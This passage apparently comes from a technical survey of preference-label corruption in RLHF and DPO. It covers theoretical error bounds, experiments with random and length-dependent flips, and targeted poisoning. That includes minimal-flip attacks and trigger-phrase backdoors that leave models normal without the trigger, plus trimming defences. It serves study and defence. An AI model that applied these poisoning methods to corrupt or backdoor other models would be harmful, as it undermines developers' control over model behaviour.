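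Overall accuracy hardly changes. If the reward model agreed with 70% of correct test labels before the fault, and its agreement falls to 30% inside the slice, its overall agreement drops only 2 points, to 68%. With 2,000 test pairs the standard error is about 1 point, so this drop is easy to dismiss as noise. If the test labels came through the same faulty process, the measured drop would be only about 0.4 points, because the reversed model agrees with most of the inverted labels.

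An overall flip rate of η can reverse any slice that holds less than 2η of the data if all the flips fall in that slice. A rate of 4% can reverse slices of up to 8%. Typical agreement between annotators implies a rate of 16%, which could reverse a slice holding nearly a third of the data.

A shared model softens this most when it cannot distinguish the slice from the rest of the data. The flips then act like an ordinary 4% flip rate, and the model learns the margin of 2 as 1.74 everywhere, including inside the slice. This is likely when the flips come from particular annotators who work on all kinds of prompts, because the text does not identify the annotator. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) studies such a mixture of faithful and adversarial annotators. If the slice is a language or topic, a large network can identify it from the text and learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

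Most cases probably lie in between, with other slices providing some evidence about what makes an answer good. Suppose this evidence counts for as much as 1,000 extra correctly labelled comparisons inside the slice. The better answer wins only 27% of the slice's own comparisons, so the ranking stays correct while the slice is small but reverses once it has more than about 1,670 comparisons. In a dataset of 100,000, the slice has 5,000, so its ranking still reverses.

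Sharing weights across slices also spreads the damage from flipped labels to other slices. In a linear model trained with DPO, flipping one label changes that pair's contribution to the training gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that this change does not depend on the current weights. If the better answers in an inverted slice tend to cite sources, for instance, the flips lower the weight on citing sources for every other slice.

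Flipping K of N labels shifts the average gradient by at most K/N times the largest change that one flip makes to a pair's gradient, so the effect stays small when there are many correct labels for the same feature. The weights move most for features about which the data contain little information. Ni and Lai (2026) make the same observation about comparisons that arrive one at a time in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*.

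### Arbitrary corruption of a fixed dataset

Some theorems assume that an adversary can see the whole dataset and then corrupt up to a fraction ε of the pairs in any way. Under this assumption, some error usually remains however large the dataset grows.

The reason is that opposite preferences can produce the same labels after an attack. If careful annotators prefer A in 88 of every 100 comparisons in some slice of the data, and an attacker flips 38 of the labels for A, the slice ends up with 50 labels for each answer. The result is the same if the annotators prefer B in 88 of every 100 and the attacker flips 38 of the labels for B, so no training method can tell which answer is better. A thousand times as much data leaves the same even split if the attacker still controls the same share. With ε = 4%, the attacker can do this to a slice holding about a tenth of the dataset.

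For classification, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) uses a similar argument to derive a lower bound on error. It constructs a case in which the same corrupted data could have come from any of several true rules, so any learner's expected error is at least about 1.5 times the share of data that is corrupted.

Unlike arbitrary corruption, random flips change the recorded share by a predictable formula that a developer can invert. If the developer knows that each label flipped with probability 0.3, a recorded share of 65% implies a true share of about 88%, up to sampling error.

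Zhou and colleagues put both kinds of error into one bound, for a linear reward model whose data contain arbitrary label corruption followed by random flips at a known rate η. With high probability, the distance between the learned and true weights is at most a constant times

(1/(γξ)) · [ε + (1/(1 − 2η)) · √(1/n)].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of labels n grows, but ε does not. The quantity ξ measures how much the data vary in the feature direction they cover worst. If only one slice covers that direction, ξ is roughly proportional to the slice's share of the data, so ε/ξ behaves like the flip rate in the slice, which was 4/5 in the earlier example.

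The other constant, γ, gets smaller as the largest possible margin grows, because a label gives little information about the size of a large margin. The value of 1/γ is about 9.5 if margins can reach 2 and about 150 if they can reach 5.

The bound depends on the order of the two faults. If annotators first slip at random and a faulty script then corrupts the records, ε in the bound becomes ε/(1 − 2η), which is 1.7 times as large at η = 20%. This happens because the training loss that corrects for random flips scales up the influence of every label, including the corrupted ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that this order was more harmful in a small language model, GPT2-large, although it also left more labels flipped in their experiment.

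*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change the answers' features as well as the labels. The paper calls this Huber contamination, although the classical Huber model mixes in bad data chosen without seeing the good data. The paper's method repeatedly leaves out the share ε of pairs whose labels look least plausible and fits a reward model to the rest. It then chooses a policy cautiously to account for the remaining uncertainty.

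As corruption becomes rarer, the error falls at a rate that depends on what the data cover. The table compares their bounds with those of Zhou and colleagues for datasets large enough to make ordinary sampling error negligible.

| Source | What the attacker may change | What the data must cover | Remaining error grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and features | Every feature direction | Nearly ε |
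| Same | Labels and features | Directions the target policy uses, in average and in difference | ε^(1/4) for small ε |
| Same | Labels and features | The same differences, plus a stricter condition on the target policy's average features | √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Every feature direction | ε |
| Same | Labels | Directions the target policy uses | √ε |

Halving the corrupted share ε halves an error proportional to ε, but it reduces an error proportional to √ε by only 29% and one proportional to ε^(1/4) by 16%. No method can do better than an error proportional to ε, according to a lower bound that Zhou and colleagues carry over from ordinary reinforcement learning to preference data.

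None of these results gives a percentage that a developer could use as a limit, because the constants are unknown or very large. The conditions can also be strict. For the first row of the table, Mandal and colleagues require ξ to be at least 5ε. If the feature vectors have length at most 1 and there are d features, ξ cannot exceed 4/d, so ε cannot exceed 0.8/d. With 4,000 features, that is 0.02% of the pairs. The practical limit is presumably less strict, since a reward model may depend on far fewer than 4,000 independent directions, but the theorem does not cover a model with 4,000 features and 1% of its pairs corrupted.

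Zhou and colleagues found a reversed inequality in the proofs of the 2024 version of this work. This error had removed the factor 1/γ from the result. The bound in the July 2026 revision includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors.

### When the error does vanish

A method can recover the true rewards if the corrupted share of labels shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. An attacker who can flip only 4,000 labels can corrupt 4% of a dataset of 100,000, but only 0.4% of a dataset of a million. If a faulty script flips the same share of labels in every batch, the corrupted share stays constant as the dataset grows.

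Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee of this kind for R³M, a training method that gives each pair its own correction to the margin and penalises the total size of the corrections. Let s be the number of corrupted pairs, n the number of all pairs, and M the number of separate rewards to learn. The squared error of the learned rewards is at most a constant times

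s/n + M/n.

The second term is the bound for clean data. If s stays below M, corruption does not change the rate at which the error falls. If s grows as the square root of n, the error still approaches zero, because the corrupted share shrinks as data is added (from 1% at 10,000 pairs to 0.1% at a million). If s is always 5% of n, the first term never shrinks. This bound is on the squared error, so the bound on the error itself grows as √ε, as in the last row of the table.

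The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and answers, each with its own reward, and fixed limits on the size of the rewards and of the corruption. Within those limits, any pairs can be corrupted, and the corruption need not be random.

The theorem does not show that R³M is more robust than ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It sets the penalty at 1/n per unit of correction, but each unit lowers the average loss by less than 1/n. The best correction is therefore zero for every pair, and R³M reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training with bounded rewards. The guarantee holds for ordinary training too, so any advantage of R³M has to come from weaker penalties, which the theorem does not cover.

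## What experiments with flipped labels have measured

Researchers measure tolerance to flips by swapping the two answers in a chosen share of a dataset's training pairs, training on the result, and usually testing on unflipped labels. In most measurements, accuracy falls noticeably only once random flips reach 20% to 30%, but the final language model's answers are often already worse by 20%. Flips that follow a pattern can do more damage at 10% than random flips do at 40%.

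None of these experiments starts from clean labels. If a dataset has a flip rate of η₀ and a researcher flips a random share m of its labels, the total flip rate is η₀ + m − 2η₀m, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If η₀ is 16%, as typical agreement between annotators implies, flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels gives totals of about 30%, 36% and 43%. The rates below are values of m.

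### Accuracy under random flips

In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained four language models as reward models on each of four public datasets, with and without flipped labels. The table shows what share of its best test accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of labels flipped.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
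| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the loss, because guessing is right half the time. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy if it only guessed. If it kept 78.9%, its accuracy would be 55%, and it would lose three quarters of its lead over guessing. If it kept 95.4%, its accuracy would be 67%, and it would lose about a sixth of that lead.

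Larger models were not more robust. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost the most, on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. Its chat version lost much less there, probably in part because Meta had already tuned it on some of that data.

The theory predicts some loss of accuracy because flips make a dataset less informative. For small margins, a dataset with 30% flips is only as informative as a clean dataset less than a sixth of its size, which is like halving the data 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model, so the flips should have lowered it by roughly 6% to 12%. The measured losses were 6% to 15%. Lost information can't fully explain the 21% loss on HH-RLHF, because extra data helped less there than on SafeRLHF. Memorised wrong labels may account for the rest.

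Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also varied the amount of data. They propose a new kind of reward model, but their ordinary Bradley–Terry baselines are more useful here. They trained two small Google models on pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, flipping either none or exactly 25% of the labels, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

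| Model | Training pairs | Held-out accuracy, 0% → 25% flips | RewardBench, 0% → 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 40,000 | 68.8% → 66.0% | 64.5% → 61.1% |
| Same | 400,000 | 72.1% → 69.5% | 68.2% → 67.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 40,000 | 74.5% → 71.2% | 75.7% → 67.5% |
| Same | 400,000 | 76.6% → 74.5% | 77.5% → 76.4% |

With ten times the data, most of the drop in RewardBench scores disappeared. In theory, a developer needs about four times as many labels when 25% are flipped, so 400,000 such pairs should be about as useful as 100,000 clean ones and more useful than 40,000. In the table, they match or beat 40,000 clean pairs in every case, which fits the theory, though this is only a rough test.

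Gemma 2's accuracy fell much more on reasoning than on average. With 40,000 pairs, flipping 25% of the labels cut its accuracy on reasoning from 75.0% to 53.0%, close to guessing, but barely changed its accuracy on easy chat questions (96.1% to 95.9%). With 400,000 pairs, its accuracy on reasoning fell only from 78.3% to 76.7%. Flips spread evenly over the data can therefore reduce accuracy much more in some categories than in others, presumably because the model had less other evidence about some kinds of answer.

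### Corrupted ratings that are not all flips

Some papers report a corruption rate that is much higher than the flip rate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings on a seven-level scale, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. Its "random label noise" replaces a share of the ratings with levels drawn at random from the seven. A positive rating that is replaced has a 3 in 7 chance of becoming negative, the same chance of staying positive and a 1 in 7 chance of becoming a tie. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses only 10.7% of the preferences.

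The table gives the converted rates for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, includes pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted.

| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
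| 50% | 21.4% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, as many ratings keep their direction as lose it, and the rest are ties, so the labels contain no information.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves a rating one level up or down at random. Even when they shifted every rating, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench. But a one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie without ever reversing it to "slightly worse". The result therefore shows that the model tolerates errors in the recorded strength of a preference. It is not evidence about systematic inversions, despite the similar name.

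The shift results also suggest how much scores vary by chance. Shifting 75% of the ratings gave a score of 80.8%, nearly 4 points lower than shifting all of them, even though the corruption was milder. The drop in the table from 84.3% to 80.4% is about the same size and could also be chance, so the first convincing evidence of harm is at 21.4% reversed preferences. These models used a loss designed for graded ratings, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model might respond differently.

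### Why accuracy barely changes

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so it doesn't register the smaller margins that random flips cause.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the probability that their reward models gave to the better answer moved towards 0.5, across all models and datasets. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect by training on a single pair thousands of times. With the ordinary loss, the model's probability for the better answer settled near 0.8 when 20% of the labels were flipped and near 0.6 when 40% were. These are the limits that the theory predicts, and the better answer still scored higher in both cases.

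Calibration can improve as the labels get worse, so it isn't necessarily a better measure than accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where it gives its choice an 80% chance of being right. Researchers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by their probability, compare each group's average prediction with how often it was right, and average the gaps. For UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues found that this error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels.

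The likely reason is that the original model was overconfident. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.90 on every pair but is right on only 72% of them, so its calibration error is 0.18. With 30% of labels flipped, the compression formula lowers 0.90 to 0.66. If accuracy also falls to 68%, the calibration error drops to 0.02, although the model now ranks answers less well. The average loss on the test labels also improves, from 0.72 to 0.63. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank answers.

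The size of a reward model's mistakes is also a weak measure because it depends on the scale of the rewards. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues counted 433 wrongly ranked pairs for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with an average margin of 3.8 in favor of the worse answer. Their own method ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average margin of 0.5. The lower count is a real improvement, but the margins aren't directly comparable because the two losses produce rewards on different scales. Flipped labels also shrink the scale, which could make mistakes look milder. Dividing the average margin on wrongly ranked pairs by the average margin on correctly ranked pairs would avoid this problem.

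The most direct sign of compression between two versions of a reward model is a smaller average margin on a fixed set of pairs. This comparison only works if the training recipe has stayed the same, since the number of passes through the data also changes the margins. Accuracy within each category is also useful, because flips can raise it in some categories and lower it in others. With 40,000 pairs and 25% of labels flipped, the first-generation Gemma model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.3% on easy chat questions but rose from 37.3% to 43.9% on hard ones. Its accuracy on the hard questions had started below 50%, so moving closer to random guessing raised it.

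Wrong labels in the test set pull the measured accuracy towards 50%, which hides part of any drop. With 16% of test labels wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score only 84%, and a true drop of 10 points would be measured as 6.8. A developer can reduce this problem by having three people label each test pair and keeping only the pairs on which all three agree. If each person is wrong 16% of the time, independently of the others, about 60% of the pairs remain, fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong, and nearly the whole drop is visible. But unanimous pairs tend to be easy ones, on which flips may do the least harm.

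### Effects on the final language model

Developers mostly care about how good the language model's answers are after training. Wang and colleagues tested this with two small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (1.7 billion), on two datasets, HH-RLHF for dialogue and TL;DR for summaries. To test a reward model, they drew 20 answers from a language model, kept the one with the highest reward, and had GPT-5 compare it with the same model's default answer. They also trained language models directly with DPO and had GPT-5 compare their answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates for the ordinary versions of both methods.

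| Method | Language model | Dataset | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best of 20 | Llama 3.2 | HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Same | Llama 3.2 | TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Same | Qwen 3 | HH-RLHF | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Same | Qwen 3 | TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO | Llama 3.2 | HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Same | Llama 3.2 | TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
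| Same | Qwen 3 | HH-RLHF | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Same | Qwen 3 | TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

At 20% flips, the reward models lost 4 points on average and DPO lost 7. At 40%, the losses were 15 and 17 points, respectively. The win rate of the Qwen model trained with DPO on TL;DR fell from 73.9% to 54.5% at 40% flips, where 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model.

Rejection sampling starts by picking the best of 20 answers. Compressed margins don't affect that choice, so the reward models must have ranked some answers wrongly. Choosing among 20 answers is also a harder test than choosing between two, because one bad answer with too high a score is enough to spoil the choice. Both compression and ranking errors can affect DPO, which may be why it lost more.

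The most striking result is for Qwen on HH-RLHF, where the answers chosen by the reward model had a win rate of only 43.9% against the default answers. By this measure, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and use the default answer. The reward model had not necessarily learned a reversed ranking, because if the default answers were better than typical samples, even a random choice among the 20 samples would win less than half the time.

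Results were similar for a larger model. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They scored it on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following. Training on the original labels raised the model's win rate from 17.1% to 32.1%, but training with 20% of the labels flipped at random raised it to only 25.1%, so the flips removed nearly half of the improvement. Three other runs on the original labels averaged 31.4% and differed by less than 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 7-point drop.

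On the same dataset, the reward models of Shen and colleagues kept at least 93% of their accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and training methods differ. Still, a developer who saw only a small drop in reward model accuracy could easily underestimate how much the flipped labels had harmed the finished language model.

### Random and patterned flips at the same rate

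Cho and colleagues also compared random flips with flips chosen by answer length, which made the labels increasingly favour shorter answers. They trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF with DPO. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the reward implied by the trained model was higher for the preferred answer.

| Flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
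| Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Dependent on length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

With 10% length-dependent flips, accuracy fell by 11.6 points, nearly twice the 6.3-point drop from 40% random flips. Accuracy was slightly higher with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%, so individual figures may be off by a few points, but the gap between the two kinds of flips at 10% is far larger than that.

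So few flips could have such a large effect if they all went against longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in a share s of pairs, and a fault flips a share f of all pairs, every one of them a pair that the longer answer should have won. The longer answer then wins only s − f of the time, so the labels favour shorter answers once f exceeds s − ½. If s is 57%, that happens when just over 7% of labels are flipped. If 40% of labels were flipped at random instead, the longer answer would still win 51.4% of pairs.

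At 10% flips in this example, only about one in six of the pairs where the longer answer should have been preferred has a wrong label. A model that could judge each answer's quality precisely would still rank these pairs correctly. A weaker model relies on cues such as length, and flips can reverse a cue that was only slightly informative. Pythia was right on only 63% of pairs even without added flips, so it may have relied heavily on such cues.

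Some training methods that withstand random flips do worse when flips depend on response length. Cho and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO meant for noisy labels, and it beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips. With 40% length-dependent flips, its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing and 7 points below ordinary DPO. Testing with random flips alone would have made Dr. DPO look like the safer method.

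These experiments used DPO. Separate reward models may be less sensitive to length, but they do respond to it. Duan and colleagues found that the scores of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model correlated at 0.49 with answer length on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the longer answer is the worse one. For Meta's social chat models, Nie and colleagues filter comparisons by differences in length and emoji count to keep the preference model from learning such superficial features. This should also limit the harm from flips that depend on length, because the model can learn less about length from the remaining pairs.

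Patterned flips are not always worse than random ones, as the walking-robot task in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* showed. Their effect depends on whether the pattern gives the model an easy wrong rule to learn and how much correct evidence contradicts it.

### The rates at which harm appeared

The table lists the lowest tested flip rate at which each measure fell clearly. Several experiments tried only one or two rates, so harm may begin at lower rates than those listed.

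| Study | Kind of flip | Rate at which harm appeared | Metric and size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Random | 30% | Reward model test accuracy: lost 5–21% of its peak |
| Duan and colleagues, 40,000 pairs | Random | 25% (only rate compared here) | RewardBench accuracy: down 3–8 points |
| Same, 400,000 pairs | Random | 25% (only rate compared here) | RewardBench accuracy: down about 1 point |
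| Afsharrad and colleagues | Random replacement of ratings | 21% reversed (50% replaced) | RewardBench accuracy: down 9 points |
| *Aligning to Illusions* | Random | 16% and 33%, for two reward models | Average margin: down by half |
| Wang and colleagues, reward models | Random | 20% | Win rate, best of 20 answers: down 2–8 points |
| Same, DPO | Random | 20% | Win rate: down 5–9 points |
| Cho and colleagues, SimPO | Random | 20% (only rate tested) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate: down 7 points |
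| Same, DPO | Random | 30% | Accuracy of the implied reward: down 5 points |
| Same, DPO | Dependent on length | 10% | Accuracy of the implied reward: down 12 points |

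## Flips chosen to steer the model

Someone who picks which labels to flip can change a model with far fewer flips than random error would need, because the chosen flips all shift the model in the same direction. In published tests, attackers who flipped or altered 3% to 5% of the preference pairs could change one behaviour, such as answer length. Reversing the effect of clean training across the whole model took many more. A defence from October 2026 reduces the damage from very large attacks, but in tests where 5% of the pairs were attacked, its most effective version did more harm than the attack.

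### Why chosen flips add up

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs includes 2,000 that compare an answer that cites sources with one that does not, and annotators preferred the answer with sources in 1,200 of them. If 40% of all labels (40,000) flip at random, the answers with sources still win by about 1,040 to 960. But an attacker can reverse the original preference, to 999 against 1,001, by flipping only 201 of the 1,200 labels, or about 0.2% of the dataset.

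The same thing happens in the training gradient. In the first worked example, the correct and flipped labels pulled in opposite directions with strengths of 0.12 and 0.88. These strengths add up to 1 at any margin, so a flip in a linear model always shifts the gradient by the same amount, the difference between the two answers' features (times β for DPO). Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and give the matching result for linear reward models.

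Random flips all favour the worse answer, so together they shrink the margins. The shifts they cause in other directions mostly cancel. Four hundred equal shifts in unrelated directions add up to only about 20 times one shift, compared with 400 times if they all point in the same direction.

In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues compared random flips with chosen ones on SHP, a public preference dataset drawn from Reddit. They flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training labels and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on the original labels. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every candidate answer the same probability. Random flips produced a divergence of 0.041. Flipping the pairs with the largest possible effect produced 0.155, and flips aimed at a particular target model produced 0.289, seven times the random figure. They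 describe the 30% flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do.

### The smallest number of flips

The fixed shift also sets a minimum number of flips. For training to settle on the attacker's chosen weights, the flips must cancel the pull of the original labels at those weights, summed over all pairs. Let G be the size of this sum. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, each flip contributes at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles G and therefore this minimum.

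*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines how many fewer flips an attacker could make and still produce the same reward function. The attacker is an annotator who can set labels but cannot change prompts or answers. Attacks can also come through ordinary users' votes when developers train on public feedback.

Fewer flips can sometimes produce the same linear reward model, because with n features the labels affect the trained weights only through n totals, one per feature. Suppose a model has one feature and three pairs, in which the better answer leads on that feature by 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. Flipping the first two labels brings the total to 0, but flipping only the third does too, and so produces the same trained model with half as many flips. When there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of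 labels share the same totals, and some of them need fewer flips than others.

Kusaka and colleagues turn this into a lower and an upper bound. Let d be the list of label changes in some existing attack, and let Pd be the part of d that the features can register (its projection onto the space the features span). The minimum number of flips is at least

‖Pd‖² / max|Pd|,

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries and the denominator is the largest entry, ignoring signs. In the example, d is (1, 1, 0) and Pd is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so the bound is (2/3)/(2/3) = 1, which is the true minimum. The upper bound comes from blending Pd with d until every label probability lies between 0 and 1, and it never exceeds the cost of the original attack. On synthetic data, the minimum began to fall below the original cost once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

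They also prove that adding features to a fixed set can't reduce the number of flips an attack needs, because the attacker must then match more totals. A developer can also use the lower bound to describe the reward functions that an untrusted annotator with k labels might be able to reach.

The proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the attacker and the developer. The attacker knows the features and can change the probability of each label by any amount, whereas a real annotator can only flip a label or leave it. The developer finds the exact minimum of the expected loss and trains only the last layer. If the developer trains the whole network instead, several reward functions may fit the labels equally well, and the theory guarantees only that the attacker's target is among them. The attack may then need only a very small change to the labels, though Kusaka and colleagues consider this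 minimum change too pessimistic a guide for defenders.

### Budgets and effects in practice

Kusaka and colleagues tested the theory on full language models, starting from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. They reduced the number of flips and trained with DPO on both the original and reduced versions.

| Dataset | Model and number of features | Labels flipped after reduction | Increase in answer length, original → reduced attack |
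|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 pairs | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 4.3% | 44% → 40% |
| Same | Llama 2 7B, 4,096 | 4.5% | 29% → 29% |
| Same | Llama 2 13B, 5,120 | 4.6% | 25% → 37% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 pairs | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 3.5% | 55% → 27% |
| Same | Llama 2 7B, 4,096 | 3.5% | 108% → 87% |
| Same | Llama 2 13B, 5,120 | 4.0% | 163% → 127% |

The reduction cut the number of flips by 8% to 30%, and within each dataset it cut more for models with fewer features, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, it cut none because there were fewer training pairs than features.

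On HH-RLHF, however, the attack on Phi-3.5-mini needed 30% fewer flips but lost half its effect, so each remaining flip achieved less than before. The drops in effect for the two Llama models are within the margin of error. The attack before this reduction in flips is probably more worrying for a developer, since it doubled the length of Llama 2 7B's answers by flipping one label in twenty.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, used similar budgets but more powerful attackers. It poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by adding a short trigger phrase to the prompts and rewriting the preferred answers to mention a brand or a political topic. It poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback by adding the same phrase and swapping answers so that the one worse on a chosen quality, such as honesty, became the preferred one. Both attacks change the text of the pairs, so these percentages are not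 flip rates, and an annotator who can only choose between two answers could not carry out either attack.

The effects varied widely among the 22 models. With the trigger present, the rewritten answers raised the frequency of the target topic by an average of less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In most cases the models behaved almost normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have detected the change.

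Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. Their fitted curves don't really support their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially alter a model. The curve for how often Llama 3 8B mentions Tesla starts at well under one mention in a thousand answers. Each extra percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplies that frequency by about four, but the first 0.1% raises it by only 15%. The curves are rough, and some predict frequencies above 100% within the tested range.

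### Targets that need many flips

Other results suggest that an attacker with a small budget cannot steer a model anywhere they like. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds invented pairs to a dataset. For a log-linear DPO model, they prove that the number of added pairs must be at least roughly

(λ/0.28) · D² − n,

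where λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights, D is the distance from the reference model's weights to the target's (less a small tolerance), and n is the number of existing pairs. Distant targets can therefore require large poisoned sets. With λ = 1 and D = 40, an attacker starting from an empty dataset needs about 5,700 pairs.

The bound subtracts n because, in the attacker's best case, the existing pairs might already point towards the target. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the result in this example is negative, so the theorem gives no protection. The upper bounds grow in proportion to the original dataset, but they only show how many added pairs are enough for the attack and don't rule out that fewer would work. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker must add a proportional number of pairs, which the upper bounds don't establish. Nika and colleagues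 leave attacks that only flip labels to future work.

An attacker limited to flips can also combine only the shifts that the existing pairs offer. Some targets may be unreachable with any number of flips, and deciding whether a target is reachable is computationally hard in general. In defence experiments on three datasets, Yang and colleagues aimed the attack at a model as far from the starting point as the clean one, but in the opposite direction. Flipping 5% of labels left 67% to 70% of the gradient that the attack had to cancel, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%. A better selection of flips might have cancelled more, and a narrower target, such as longer answers, may need far fewer flips.

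### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

The defence relies on the same fixed shift as the attack. A developer can't tell which labels an attacker flipped, but in a log-linear model they can calculate beforehand how much damage each flip *could* do. The first version, Trim-K, has three steps:

1. For every pair, compute a score equal to β times the length of the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. Flipping the label reverses the direction of this difference but not its length, so the score is correct even for a pair that an attacker has already flipped.
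2. Choose K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and remove the K pairs with the highest scores.
3. Train with ordinary DPO on the rest.

Soft-Trim-K keeps the K pairs but gives them less weight. In the main experiment, with K = 48,000, the weights rose from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 for the 48,000th.

The guarantee for Trim-K covers every choice of up to K flips. Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest score among the pairs left after trimming. At most K of the remaining labels are wrong, and each shifts the gradient by at most δ, so these flips move the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Removing pairs also biases training, even on clean data. This bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores, and it never exceeds 4βK/N. Dividing the sum of the two bounds by the curvature of the loss limits how far the final weights can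 be from those of clean training, however long training lasts. The proof assumes that the weights stay within a fixed distance of where they started.

This does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose N is 100,000, K is 5,000, the removed scores average 1.5 and δ is 1.2. The surviving flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.063, and the bias from removing pairs can shift it by up to 0.135, for a total of 0.198. Without a defence, 5,000 flips could shift it by at most 0.075. The actual bias can be much smaller than its limit because the gradients of the removed pairs partly cancel, so experiments are needed to show whether trimming helps.

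Yang and colleagues also tested both methods with a quadratic penalty on moving away from the starting weights. The penalty increases the curvature, which limits the effect of an attack, but it adds its own bias. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean model on SHP with 30% of labels flipped; lower is better. The developer's K is correct in each case.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effect | Targeted flips |
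|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

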